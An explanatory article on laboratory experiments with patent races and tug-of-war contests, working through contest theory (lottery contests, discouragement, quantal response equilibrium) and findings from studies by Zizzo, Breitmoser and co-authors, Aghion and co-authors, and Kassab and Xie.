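# Laboratory experiments on patent races and tug-of-war contests

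## How a research race becomes a laboratory game, and what theory predicts

In a research race, rival firms spend money in pursuit of the same discovery, and only the first to reach it profits. The standard example is the patent race, in which the winner gets a legal monopoly over the invention and the losers recover nothing they spent. Economists have modeled such races mathematically since the early 1980s and have more recently run them as laboratory experiments. Volunteers at computer terminals invest round after round, watch the gap between themselves and a rival, and collect a prize only if they win. These experiments range from a 2002 patent race to a 2026 game framed as a race to build advanced AI. They test whether people invest more than they would if they calculated correctly and cared only about their earnings, whether those who fall behind give up, and whether those who get ahead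 relax.

### Why economists go to the laboratory

Outsiders can usually find out who won a patent, but rarely what each rival spent on it or how close the loser came. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) explain in *Experimental Research on Contests* that in patent races, as in wars and lobbying, data on effort can be impossible to collect, and data on costs and abilities often belong to the firms. Missing data on the gap between rivals are a particular problem, because nobody can test a theory about how followers behave without knowing who was behind at the time and whether they knew it.

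Some economists have studied sport, where the score is public. But a score is only an outcome, as Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) point out in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, and anyone who studies tennis results has to infer how much effort the players made. A player who loses the first two sets may have become discouraged, or may have been the weaker player from the start. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize, the cost of effort and the rule for winning, and records every decision. The experimenter can also assign one player a head start, so that being behind does not indicate lesser ability.

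The drawback is that "effort" becomes a number that participants type into a box. Mago and her co-authors chose this deliberately, because real tasks, such as solving mazes or adding up figures, bring in fatigue, boredom and excitement, which are not in the theory they wanted to test.

Their sessions at Chapman University in California followed a fairly typical pattern. Twelve undergraduates sat at terminals and could not communicate. Each started with $15 to cover losses, since in these games the loser pays too. The experimenter read the rules aloud, and everyone completed a quiz on them before play began. In each of 20 periods, the software paired every student with a random, anonymous opponent for a contest of two or three battles. For each battle, students entered a bid from 0 to 100 "francs", using a table and a calculator that gave the chance of winning for any pair of bids. After every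 battle, the screen showed both bids and the winner. At the end, the experimenters picked two periods at random and based payment on those alone, at 25 francs to the dollar. A session took about an hour and a half, and students left with $20 on average.

Some of these design choices can affect the results. Experimenters rematch players at random because two people who meet repeatedly may learn to keep their bids low together, a possibility that Sheremeta (2013) raises in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. Paying for only two periods keeps students from changing their bids because they have become richer or poorer during the experiment. The ceiling on bids also matters, because a confused player who types numbers at random would bid half the ceiling on average. In Sheremeta's example, four players compete for a prize of 120 and the theoretical bid is 22.5. The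 confused player averages 30 if the ceiling is 60, but only 20 if it is 40. The same confusion can therefore look like too much investment or too little, depending on the ceiling the experimenter chose.

Longer races need a slightly different routine, because a pair has to stay together until somebody finishes. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) rematched participants only between races, and each person played ten races. Before every decision, both players could see all past choices, each player's progress and what it had cost. Instructions and a quiz took up 45 minutes of a two-hour session, which suggests that the game takes some effort to understand.

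### The vocabulary of contests

Economists define a contest as any game in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize. Many contests consist of a series of battles, each with its own winner, and they differ in how the battles determine who gets the prize. In a race, the prize goes to the first player to reach a fixed amount of progress or a fixed number of wins. A best-of-three tennis match, for example, is a race to two sets. In a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first player to get a fixed number of wins *ahead*, so each win by one side cancels a win by the other and the contest can go on for ever. In both, the player who is ahead is the leader and the other is the follower.

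Each battle also needs a rule that determines the winner based on what the players spend, and most experiments use one of two. In a lottery contest, a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total spending, so someone who bids 30 against 10 has a 75% chance of winning. (Economists also call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who proposed it in 1980.) In an all-pay auction, the higher bidder wins for certain, and both players pay their bids. Real research presumably falls somewhere between the lottery, which leaves a great deal to luck, and the auction, which leaves nothing to it.

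Economists measure a contest's cost by rent dissipation, which is the rivals' combined spending as a share of the prize's value. If two firms each spend 30 pursuing a patent worth 100, they dissipate 60 percent of its value.

### One battle

Take a single lottery contest between two players for a prize worth V. Both want to maximise their expected earnings and neither minds risk. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first player can expect

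V · x/(x + y) − x.

If a player spends x and the rival spends y, a little more spending raises the player's chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)². With a prize worth V, the player gains by spending more until V · y/(x + y)² = 1. The rival faces the same condition with x and y exchanged. Both conditions hold only when x = y, and then each player spends V/4. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected gain of V/2 − V/4 = V/4. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing their own spending alone. Together the players dissipate half the value of the prize. With n players, each spends (n − 1)V/n² in equilibrium.

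A player who expects the rival to spend y does best by spending √(yV) − y, which is never more than V/4. Spending more than that is unnecessary if the rival is timid and not worthwhile if the rival is reckless. So a wrong guess about the rival cannot explain a bid above V/4, as Sheremeta notes. The player must have made some other kind of mistake or must want something besides money.

### Three battles, working back from the end

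The next game is a best-of-three contest between the same two players. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, used this example to explain why American presidential candidates campaign so heavily in the first states to vote and why the losers there withdraw so early. Mago and colleagues later ran it in the laboratory with a prize of 100 francs. Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last battle and using the result to work out what the earlier ones are worth.

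Suppose each player has won one battle, so the third decides who wins the prize, V. The players can't recover what they spent on the first two battles, so that spending shouldn't affect what they do next. They are now in a one-shot lottery contest for V, and by the result above, each spends V/4 and expects a net gain of V/4.

One step earlier, in the second battle, one player leads by one win to nil. A leader who wins again collects V. A leader who loses goes on to a third battle, which is worth V/4 to each player. The leader therefore has the difference, 3V/4, at stake in the second battle. The follower gets nothing by losing and reaches the third battle by winning, so the follower has V/4 at stake, a third of what the leader has.

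When two players have different stakes, a and b, the same marginal reasoning implies that the first spends a²b/(a + b)² and the second spends ab²/(a + b)², so their spending is proportional to their stakes. With a = 3V/4 and b = V/4, the leader spends 9V/64, the follower spends 3V/64, and the leader wins the battle with probability 3/4.

From these figures, the leader's position has an expected value of (3/4)V + (1/4)(V/4) − 9V/64 = 43V/64, while the follower's has an expected value of only (1/4)(V/4) − 3V/64 = V/64.

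The winner of the first battle moves to a position worth 43V/64 and the loser to one worth V/64. Both players therefore have the same amount at stake, 42V/64 or 21V/32, and each spends a quarter of it, 21V/128.

| Position | At stake | Spending | Spending if V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First battle, each player | 21V/32 | 21V/128 | 16.4 |
| Second battle, leader | 3V/4 | 9V/64 | 14.1 |
| Second battle, follower | V/4 | 3V/64 | 4.7 |
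| Third battle (if any), each player | V | V/4 | 25.0 |

The contest reaches a third battle only one time in four. On average, each player spends about 32 competing for a prize of 100 and has a net gain of 18. Together they spend 64 percent of the prize.

The bids in the table depend only on the score. Whether the leader won the first battle with a bid of 5 or 50 makes no difference to the second. Economists call an equilibrium Markov perfect when the players' strategies are best replies to each other and depend only on the players' current positions. In the race that Kassab and Xie studied, the positions are the two players' distances from the finishing line. A player who follows such a strategy does not take revenge, keep spending to justify past spending, or bid higher for having just won. Real people may well do all of these things, and several of the experiments can detect such behavior.

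### Why followers should fade and leaders ease off

With a prize of 100, a player who loses the first battle lowers their bid from 16.4 to 4.7 in the second. This drop, called the discouragement effect, is only partly due to poor odds. Winning the second battle would only draw the follower level, and both players would then spend 25 on the deciding battle. That spending would use up much of what the follower could win back.

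The leader has more at stake in the second battle than in the first (75 against 65.6), yet bids a little less (14.1 against 16.4). In this game, the leader bids less only because the follower does. If the follower kept bidding 16.4, the leader's best reply would be about 18.7, which is higher than the opening bid. An experimenter who finds that leaders don't reduce their bids therefore has to check what the followers bid before calling it a mistake. The leader's reduction is also only about a seventh, while the follower cuts spending by more than two thirds, so it will be harder to detect in noisy data.

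Discouragement increases the advantage of winning the first battle. The winner of that battle has a 7/8 chance of winning the prize, compared with 3/4 if both players bid equally in every battle.

*Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) shows that the effect becomes total under all-pay rules. In a deciding battle, the combined bids of two evenly matched players equal the whole prize on average, so reaching the decider is worth nothing. The follower therefore has no reason to bid in the second battle, and the leader wins the prize at almost no further cost. The serious bidding all takes place in the first battle, where the players again use up the full prize on average. Likewise, in a tug-of-war with all-pay battles, players bid seriously only when they are level. Whether a follower should quit or just bid less thus depends on how much luck there is in a battle. In the lottery version, a bid of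 4.7 still gives the follower one chance in four of winning the battle, so bidding nothing would be a mistake.

The effect is not limited to three-battle contests. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014) note in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* that in the patent-race models of the 1980s, including those of Christopher Harris and John Vickers, the laggard gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved the most general result in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. They showed that when chance plays a large enough part in each battle, as it does in a lottery contest, total spending in a best-of series or a tug-of-war stays below the value of the prize by a margin that does not shrink to zero, however long the contest.

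They trace this to how such contests are scored. Only the number of wins counts, not their order, so an early win never loses its value and a leader's advantage can grow without limit. Their counterexample is a contest that goes to the first player to win a set number of battles *in a row*. There a single defeat wipes out the leader's streak, so the follower always has a reason to compete, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the required streak gets longer. It seems to me that the theory's most useful prediction outside the laboratory is that followers should be discouraged where leads last, and much less so where one setback can erase them.

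### Two yardsticks for spending

In the one-shot lottery contest, both players would do better than in equilibrium if they spent nothing and let chance decide. Each would still win half the time, but would expect V/2 instead of V/4. Neither can rely on the other to spend nothing, however, because any bid, however small, wins the prize for certain against a rival who spends nothing. Two players who make no mistakes therefore spend half the prize's value between them.

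Spending can be "too much" relative to either the *equilibrium* or the *joint optimum*. Experimenters call spending above the equilibrium overinvestment. Sheremeta expresses it as an overbidding rate, the excess over the equilibrium bid divided by that bid. Spending above the joint optimum is waste from the players' joint point of view. Suppose two people each bid 40 for a prize of 100 in a single lottery contest. The equilibrium bid is 25, so their overbidding rate is 60 percent. Together they have wasted 80, of which the game's incentives account for 50. Only the remaining 30 has to be explained by error or by motives other than money.

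In a race with a finishing line, someone has to invest to reach it, so the joint optimum is no longer zero investment. Kassab and Xie calculated the equilibrium and the highest possible joint earnings for a race with a prize of 20 units. When two players start level at the far end of the course, both invest at the highest rate all the way in equilibrium and earn 10.4 between them, although they could have earned 16.8. When one player has a head start of two steps, the follower is discouraged from investing at all and the leader proceeds at the cheap, slow rate. Together they earn 17.2, the most that the race allows.

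Neither yardstick measures the benefit to people outside the contest. Tullock was thinking of lobbying, where the rivals' spending is a loss. But research can benefit outsiders, and Sheremeta remarks that a social planner might want more of it in patent races.

For a best-of-three with a prize of 100, each of the three questions can be answered by comparing numbers. Players overinvest if they spend more than 32 per contest on average. Followers are discouraged if their bids fall after a defeat, towards 4.7 and well below the leader's. Leaders slacken if they bid less than they did when the score was level, though whether they should depends on the follower they face. The answer to one question does not settle the others. Players who doubled every bid in the table would have an overbidding rate of 100 percent and would still show the full discouragement effect.

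## Races in which investment buys only a chance of progress

Every battle in a best-of-three contest has a winner, so someone always moves closer to the prize. In research, by contrast, a firm and its rival can both spend a year's budget and learn nothing useful. Three sets of experiments include this risk by letting participants spend money to raise their chance of advancing, without guaranteeing that they will.

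Brüggemann and Bizer (2016), in *Laboratory experiments in innovation research*, trace such experiments back to Isaac and Reynolds, who simulated a one-stage invention in 1988. The first success ends a one-stage game, so no player is ever ahead or behind. Studying how people react to being ahead or behind requires an invention with several stages.

### The multi-stage race

The theory for such a race comes from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Most earlier models included either luck in research or rivals who respond to each other as the race goes on, while theirs include both. Their main model is a tug-of-war because it tracks only the gap between the firms. In their second model each firm has its own distance to the finish, so the firms can be level early on or level with one step to go.

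A small example of the second kind shows how the incentives work. Its numbers are illustrative and not taken from Harris and Vickers. The prize is 100. Each player chooses a success rate z, the average number of steps per month, and pays 50z² a month for it, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Neither player minds waiting.

At rate z, a slightly higher rate costs 100z per unit of increase, so a player raises z until 100z equals the value of a success. Suppose each player needs one more step, and let v be the value of that position. A success then gains the player 100 − v, and a success by the rival loses the player v. Each month the player gains z(100 − v) on average from its own successes and pays 50z². At the best z, this cost is half the gain. The other half must equal the expected loss from the rival's successes, zv, because the position's value stays the same until someone succeeds.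 So z(100 − v)/2 = zv, which gives v = 33.3 and z = 0.67. The other positions can be solved by working backwards, since each success leads to a position whose value is already known.

| Steps still needed | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Leader's monthly spending | Follower's monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
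| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Whenever there is a gap, the leader spends more than the follower. When one player has one step left, both spend the most if they are level, and less the further behind the other player is. At "1 and 3", where the leader has one step left and the follower has three, total spending is small and the follower contributes only a seventh of it. The race is then approaching a monopoly, with one firm doing nearly all the research, and doing it slowly. Level players also spend more near the end of the race than at the start.

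Harris and Vickers proved that, in the tug-of-war, leaders make more effort than followers and effort rises as the gap narrows. They needed extra conditions to prove this for the race with two distances, perhaps because a player who moves from "2 and 2" to "1 and 2" opens a gap, which ought to lower spending, but also gets closer to the prize, which raises it. In the table, the leader's spending rises slightly after this move, from 6.4 to 7.2.

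The follower stays in this race because it can still overtake the leader. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes drive out a rival that cannot leapfrog it. Research in several stages allows leapfrogging, so the firms keep competing.

Followers may have good reason to try harder than leaders. In the small race, money that failed to produce a step last month does not improve a firm's chances this month. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, dropped that assumption and let firms build up knowledge as they spend. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind then works to catch up. Persistence by a follower is therefore not always a mistake, so experimenters have to compare followers with the prediction for the race they are in.

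### Zizzo's test

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) reports a laboratory experiment on the multi-stage race. The results had circulated as an Oxford working paper in 2001. Participants invested over several periods and competed for a money prize. As in the theory, the outcome of each investment was uncertain, and players could change their spending during the race.

One prediction appeared to hold. According to the abstract, players who were level invested more when they were closer to the end. But Zizzo also found that investment rose with progress in general, which the theory did not explain. Perhaps the level players invested more only because they were nearing the finish, and not because they were close to a rival.

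The two explanations make different predictions when a leader pulls away. Under the strategic explanation, a leader in the small race above who moves from "2 and 3" to "1 and 3" should cut monthly spending from 4.9 to 1.4, since the follower is no longer much of a threat. If leaders spend more just because the end is near, spending should rise instead. Zizzo reports that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted, which counts against the strategic explanation.

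Leaders also failed to outspend followers, at least when the followers were not far behind. This departs substantially from the theory, in which a leader in the small race with one step to go and a lead of one spends more than twice as much as the follower. Equal spending could mean that followers were too persistent, that leaders were too relaxed, or some of each. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for whether followers quit and whether leaders slacken.

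The last prediction also failed, because the race did not approach monopoly as the gap grew. The abstract's exception for "heavily lagging" followers suggests that those far behind invested less than leaders, but they evidently still invested enough to remain competitors. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

The abstract's comparisons are between positions, so they don't show whether the participants as a group invested more than the equilibrium amount. Zizzo's next experiment, with two co-authors, bears on that question as well.

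### A race with no finishing line

Firms that compete for one patent often go on to compete for the next. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) therefore studies a race with no finishing line. Luck still affected progress, but players could win several prizes and had no fixed last round to plan towards.

In theory, the firms in a perpetual race may keep competing, with the follower always trying to catch up, or one may get ahead and stay there while the other gives up. Breitmoser and his co-authors call the second outcome entrenched leadership, and total research spending is lower in that case. Very small changes in the parameters can switch the prediction from one outcome to the other.

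Such sensitivity is to be expected if players never make mistakes. A follower will always invest if the expected gain is slightly more than the cost, and never if it is slightly less. Once the follower stops investing, the leader doesn't have to defend the lead as hard, which changes what the lead is worth to both players in later rounds. A tiny change in costs or prizes can therefore alter the rest of the race.

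Participants changed their behavior much less than the theory predicted. In most treatments, their races tended towards entrenched leadership, whether or not the theory predicted it. *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), an earlier version of the study by the same three economists, reports this pattern in three of the four treatments, the exception being a control treatment. Investment was highest when rivals were close.

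The 2006 abstract also mentions "evidence of average over-investment". The abstracts of the 2008 version and the published article omit this finding but don't retract it. The evidence is modest because the average covers treatments with very different predictions. Participants might invest far too much where the theory predicts that followers will quit and too little where it predicts strong competition.

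### Equilibrium with mistakes

Breitmoser and colleagues explained their results with quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors, but make an error less often when it would reduce their payoff more. Each player also takes into account that the other errs. *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 1995 paper by McKelvey and Palfrey.

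In the most common version, a player who can either invest or stay idle invests with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λg)),

where g is the average gain from investing rather than staying idle, and λ measures the player's precision. If λ is zero, the player tosses a coin. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the better option. With λ = 0.2, someone who would gain 10 by investing does so 88% of the time, while someone who would gain only 1 does so 55% of the time.

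Suppose that in one round of a race, the leader and the follower can each invest or stay idle. The leader gains 2 by investing if the follower stays idle, but 10 if the follower invests, because the lead is then at risk. The follower gains 11 by investing if the leader stays idle, but only 1 if the leader invests.

Without mistakes, the leader always invests, since the leader gains by investing whether or not the follower does. The follower then gains 1 by investing and always invests too, so the race is contested. If both of the follower's gains are 2 points lower, at 9 and −1, the follower loses 1 by investing when the leader invests. The follower therefore never invests, and the leader becomes entrenched.

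Let both players err, with λ = 0.2, and keep the lower gains. The equilibrium takes a few rounds of reasoning to find:

1. Against a leader who always invests, the follower loses 1 by investing. The formula gives a 45% chance of doing so anyway.
2. Against a follower who invests 45% of the time, the leader gains 5.6 by investing, and so does it 75% of the time.
3. A leader who is idle a quarter of the time is easier to catch. The follower's average gain is now +1.5, and the chance of investing rises to 57%.
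4. The leader responds to the more active follower by investing 79% of the time, which brings the follower down a little.

The numbers settle at 56% for the follower and 78% for the leader, where each player's behavior is a noisy best response to the other's. With the higher gains of 11 and 1, the same steps lead to 64% and 81%.

| Precision (λ) | Follower invests, higher gains | Follower invests, lower gains |
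|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% |

This reproduces the main finding of the experiment. The standard equilibrium moves from one extreme to the other, while players with λ = 0.2 barely change their behavior. A follower who keeps investing need not be stubborn, because investing makes money on average once leaders are idle a fifth of the time, although in the theory without mistakes the follower should never invest.

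In the example, the same kind of mistake causes overinvestment when the theory predicts little investment and underinvestment when it predicts a lot. With the lower gains, an average of 1.34 players invest per round, compared with 1 in the standard equilibrium. With the higher gains, the average is 1.45, compared with 2.

In a race of many rounds, the value of being ahead or behind depends on the mistakes both players will make later, so the calculation has to cover every position. Breitmoser and his co-authors therefore built errors into Markov perfect equilibrium, in which choices depend only on current positions. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, later formally defined this kind of equilibrium for a broad class of such games and proved that one always exists. As precision increases without limit, the mistakes vanish and the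 result is an ordinary Markov perfect equilibrium.

The version with errors matched the participants' behavior qualitatively and, for the most part, quantitatively. It also accounted for the high investment between close rivals. Breitmoser and colleagues say in the 2008 abstract that monetary incentives and errors were largely enough to explain this investment, and that the desire to beat the other person played little part.

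The good fit calls for some caution because the theory with errors has a parameter, λ, that the standard theory lacks, and adjusting λ to the data should improve the match. Still, λ can't produce every pattern of behavior. In the small game, no value of λ would make the follower invest less often when the gains are higher.

### Step-by-step innovation

A follower's gain from catching up depends on how much two firms can earn when they are level. Catching up is profitable if the firms avoid undercutting each other, but it brings in nothing if they compete until prices fall to cost. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) varied these earnings in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, and their 2014 working paper describes the design and results in detail.

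Participants played in pairs. In each round, one player could invest by choosing a percentage chance, n, of moving up one technological step, at a cost of 600(n/100)² points. A 10% chance cost 6 points and a 50% chance cost 150. At the end of the round, a player who was ahead received 200 points and a player who was behind received nothing. Level players received 100 points each in one treatment, as if they had shared a monopoly, and nothing in the other. Aghion and his co-authors use "more competition" to mean a smaller income for level firms.

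The follower also had 30 percentage points added to its chance of success without investing, because copying is easier than inventing. In the main experiment, nobody could get more than one step ahead, so whenever there was a gap only the follower invested. This keeps the game simple, but the main experiment therefore can't show whether leaders slacken.

Fiercer competition, meaning a lower income for tied players, should encourage level players to invest and discourage followers. Success raises a level player's income from 100 to 200 points if ties pay well, and from 0 to 200 if they pay nothing. Economists call the stronger incentive that results the escape-competition effect. A follower who draws level gains 100 points if ties pay well and none if they pay nothing, so followers have less reason to invest when competition is fierce. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after the economist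 Joseph Schumpeter.

Catching up may be worthwhile even when a tie pays nothing, because a player who has drawn level can go on to take the lead. Because this takes time, followers should give up more readily if the game is likely to end soon.

The main experiment took place at ETH Zurich in December 2013, with 86 participants, mostly students. Everyone played under both levels of competition. In some sessions the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and in others 80%. Before the first round, participants stated how much they would invest if they started level and how much if they started one step behind. The software then picked the starting position at random. Aghion and his co-authors based their main analysis on these first decisions, since later in the game people may be behind because of how they have played. Each participant made six of these decisions for starting level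 and six for starting behind.

The table shows roughly what chance of success participants bought, inferred from the absolute and relative differences that Aghion and colleagues report. Next to each figure, it gives the equilibrium choice for players who maximize their expected points, calculated from the costs and incomes above.

| Position and length of game | Ties pay 100: actual | Ties pay 100: equilibrium | Ties pay nothing: actual | Ties pay nothing: equilibrium |
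|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, short game | 21% | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| Level, long game | 28% | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Follower, short game | 26% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Follower, long game | 30% | 17% | 24% | 5% |

A simple calculation comes close to the short-game predictions. If the game were certain to end after the current round and success were worth G points, raising the chance of success from n% by one percentage point would bring in G/100 points on average and cost 0.12n. The best choice would then be n = G/12, which is 8% for a gain of 100 and 17% for a gain of 200. The predictions differ slightly from these figures because there is a small chance of further rounds.

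Both effects of competition appeared. When ties paid nothing, level players raised their investment by about 6 percentage points (28 percent) in the short game and about 10 points (35 percent) in the long one. Followers cut theirs by about 11 points (42 percent) in the short game and about 6 points (20 percent) in the long one. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The evidence on the length of the game is weaker. For level players, the difference between a rise of 6 points and one of 10 could easily be noise (p = 0.26). For followers, the discouraging effect was significantly stronger in the short game in one test (p = 0.02), but the difference was only marginally significant in the regressions. In equilibrium, moreover, the follower's cut is smaller in the long game only as a proportion of investment (about 70 percent, against nearly all of it in the short game).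 In percentage points, it is slightly larger (12 against 9). Followers in the experiment made smaller cuts in the long game on both measures.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of these changes, which is what interested Aghion and colleagues. But participants invested more than the equilibrium amount in all eight cases, and followers exceeded it by the most. When ties paid nothing and the game would probably end at once, a follower had almost nothing to gain by investing, but the average follower still invested enough for a 15% chance of drawing level.

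The working paper gives the average length of the short games as 2.2 rounds, but an 80% chance of stopping implies an average of 1.25. If the games did average 2.2 rounds, predicted investment would be somewhat higher, at 12% and 25% for level players and 12% and 1% for followers. The participants' averages are above these figures too.

Quantal response equilibrium offers a plausible explanation, because mistakes in this game cost little. A player whose choice is d percentage points away from the best one loses 0.06d² points on average. A follower whose best choice was zero could err only upwards, and buying a 15% chance of success lost such a player 13.5 points on average, or about 7 Swiss centimes. A taste for risk or for winning would push choices in the same direction, so the averages don't identify the cause.

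In a second experiment, with 118 participants, pairs competed for a fixed 50 rounds. The two players started level and took turns deciding whether to invest, and a leader could now get more than one step ahead. In an intermediate treatment, players who were level earned 50 each.

When Aghion and his co-authors increased competition by paying level players less, ties became less common. Each 50-point cut reduced the share of rounds in which the pair was level by about 5 percentage points, because level players invested more to get ahead. Competition also increased research overall. The leading player finished on step 11.7 on average when ties paid 100 points, 12.2 when they paid 50 and 13.5 when they paid nothing.

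In the early rounds of this longer game, followers who were one step behind invested more when ties paid nothing than when ties paid something. The pattern reversed only towards the end, a change that the short games could not have shown. Catching up early was a step towards taking the lead, but catching up with few rounds left risked ending in a tie and earning nothing. However, participants were not randomly assigned to be behind, so those who trailed under one treatment may have differed from those who trailed under another.

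### Close rivals and persistent followers

The three studies give varying degrees of support to the idea that people invest more against a close rival. Breitmoser and colleagues found clear evidence for it. In the Zurich experiment, level players invested more than followers only when a tie paid nothing. When a tie paid 100, they invested slightly less. Zizzo found higher investment by level players near the finish, but this may have been due more to the nearness of the finish than to that of the rival. Kassab and Xie later found the clearest support in a race to a known target, where level players invested the most.

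Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which participants could do their research jointly or alone. Pairs who started level were more likely to cooperate than pairs in which one participant started ahead, but they stopped working together as they approached the finish.

The results differ more for followers. In Zizzo's experiment, followers kept pace with the leader unless they were far behind. In most of the perpetual races, followers ended up behind a leader they did not displace. In the Zurich experiment, followers responded to the value of catching up and to how long they would have to profit from it. On average, they kept investing even in the least favorable case.

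The size of the gap may explain part of the difference. The Zurich followers were one step behind and had a free bonus on their chance of success, and Zizzo's persistent followers were still close to the leader. In the perpetual races, a lead could last, and followers who fell far behind had no approaching finish to encourage them. The three studies do not isolate this factor, because they also differ in their prizes, costs and length of the game.

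## A race to a known target: Kassab and Xie

Kassab and Xie removed the luck that could help a follower catch up in Zizzo's race and in the Zurich games. Their players get exactly the progress they pay for, and each can see how far both have to go, so a follower can work out whether the leader is still within reach. In equilibrium, players who are level compete as hard as they can, and a follower who is two points behind quits at once.

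### The rules

Two players race to collect 16 points of knowledge, and the winner gets a prize of 20 units. In each round, both choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 without seeing the other's choice. Low effort (1) costs 0.2 units and brings one point. High effort (2) costs 0.8 units and brings two points, so each point costs twice as much. If both players invest in the same round, at either level, each also gets a bonus point.

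If both players reach 16 in the same round, the one with more points wins, and they split the prize if they are tied. The race also ends, with no prize, if both players choose zero for three rounds in a row.

The bonus represents knowledge that leaks between rivals, which economists call a spillover. A player who invests nothing gets no bonus, on the theory that a firm must do some research of its own to use what others have found. This ability to learn from others is the "absorptive capacity" in the paper's title.

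The rest of the game comes from Fudenberg and colleagues, whose 1983 paper includes a race with the same three effort levels and no spillovers. Halmenschlager's *Spillovers and Absorptive Capacity in a Patent Race* (2006) added the spillovers. In its analysis, spillovers make the leader less aggressive and revive the follower, who may then catch up. They also tend to speed up innovation.

### Why a two-point gap should end the race

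Backward induction works here too. Suppose each player has 15 points. If both choose high effort, they tie and each keeps 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. If only one chooses low effort, that player saves 0.6 but finishes one point behind and wins nothing. If the rival chooses low effort, a player who chooses high effort wins the whole prize instead of half. So both choose high effort, and the same holds for ties earlier in the race.

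Now suppose the leader has 15 points and the follower 14. If the leader chooses low effort, the follower can draw level by choosing high effort. If the leader is certain to choose high effort, the follower can't catch up and should quit. But if the follower is certain to quit, the leader should save money by choosing low effort, which makes it worthwhile for the follower to try to catch up. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players randomize in equilibrium.

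The probabilities follow from the costs. The follower gets nothing by quitting, while chasing costs 0.8 and brings in 10 if the leader coasts, so the follower is indifferent when the leader coasts 8% of the time. The leader keeps 19.2 for certain with high effort. Coasting leaves 19.8 if the follower quits and 9.8 if the follower chases, so the leader is indifferent when the follower chases 6% of the time.

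A follower who is one point behind thus earns nothing on average. A follower who is two points behind can gain at most one point in a round on a leader who is investing, so chasing costs 0.8 and leads, at best, to a position worth zero. This follower does better to quit, and the leader then finishes unopposed. The bonus doesn't change this argument, because it goes to both players and leaves the gap the same.

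The two-point threshold depends on how quickly the leader notices a chase. A follower can make up one point only because the leader learns of the extra effort after the round is over. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that if rounds were half as long, with half as much progress in each, followers would quit at half the gap. The lead needed to end the race shrinks to zero as the delay does. A bigger prize would let tied players keep up high effort over a longer race, but the position of a follower two points behind would still be worth zero.

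### What a level start costs

Two players who start at zero and make the maximum effort every round collect three points a round, including the bonus. They finish together after six rounds, having paid 4.8 each. Each gets half the prize, for a net gain of 5.2, or 10.4 for the pair.

If both players had chosen low effort throughout, they would have collected two points a round and finished together after eight rounds. Each would have paid only 1.6 and kept 8.4, or 16.8 together. But a player who alone switches to high effort in the last round wins outright and keeps 17.8. Switching earlier can also secure the prize, because a player with a one-point lead can win by choosing high effort in every remaining round. A player who takes the lead in the first round is therefore sure of keeping at least 13.6.

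A leader who starts with two points against none coasts for 14 rounds, which costs 2.8 and leaves 17.2. The head start saves the pair 0.4 units of research because the leader already has two of the points. Nearly all of the improvement over 10.4 comes from the absence of a contest, and the leader gets the whole improvement.

### The experiment

Kassab and Xie ran eight sessions in Montreal with 94 participants, who played 470 races in total. Each person played five long races, in which the player with fewer points started at 0, and five short ones, in which that player started at 8. In each set of five, one race began level, two began with a two-point gap and two with a four-point gap. For each gap, everyone started ahead in one race and behind in the other. Half the sessions began with the long races and half with the short ones.

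The prize was worth 5 Canadian dollars, and a round of high effort cost 20 cents. Participants earned $29.48 on average, including $10 for turning up.

One player won outright in 415 races, the pair split the prize in 50, and 5 races ended without a winner. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. That fits the theory well, but it doesn't show that followers quit, because leaders could win just as often against followers who chased them to the end and failed. Kassab and Xie also recorded the choices players made at each gap, which distinguishes followers who quit from those who kept chasing.

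| Position at start of round | Zero effort | Low effort | High effort | Equilibrium choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% | Zero |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% | Zero |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% | Zero |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% | Low |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% | Low |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% | Low |

Followers quit later than the theory predicts. In theory, everyone gives up at two points behind, but only about a fifth did, and three fifths chose the most expensive option. At four points behind, half had stopped investing. At five or more points behind, followers invested nothing about 94% of the time.

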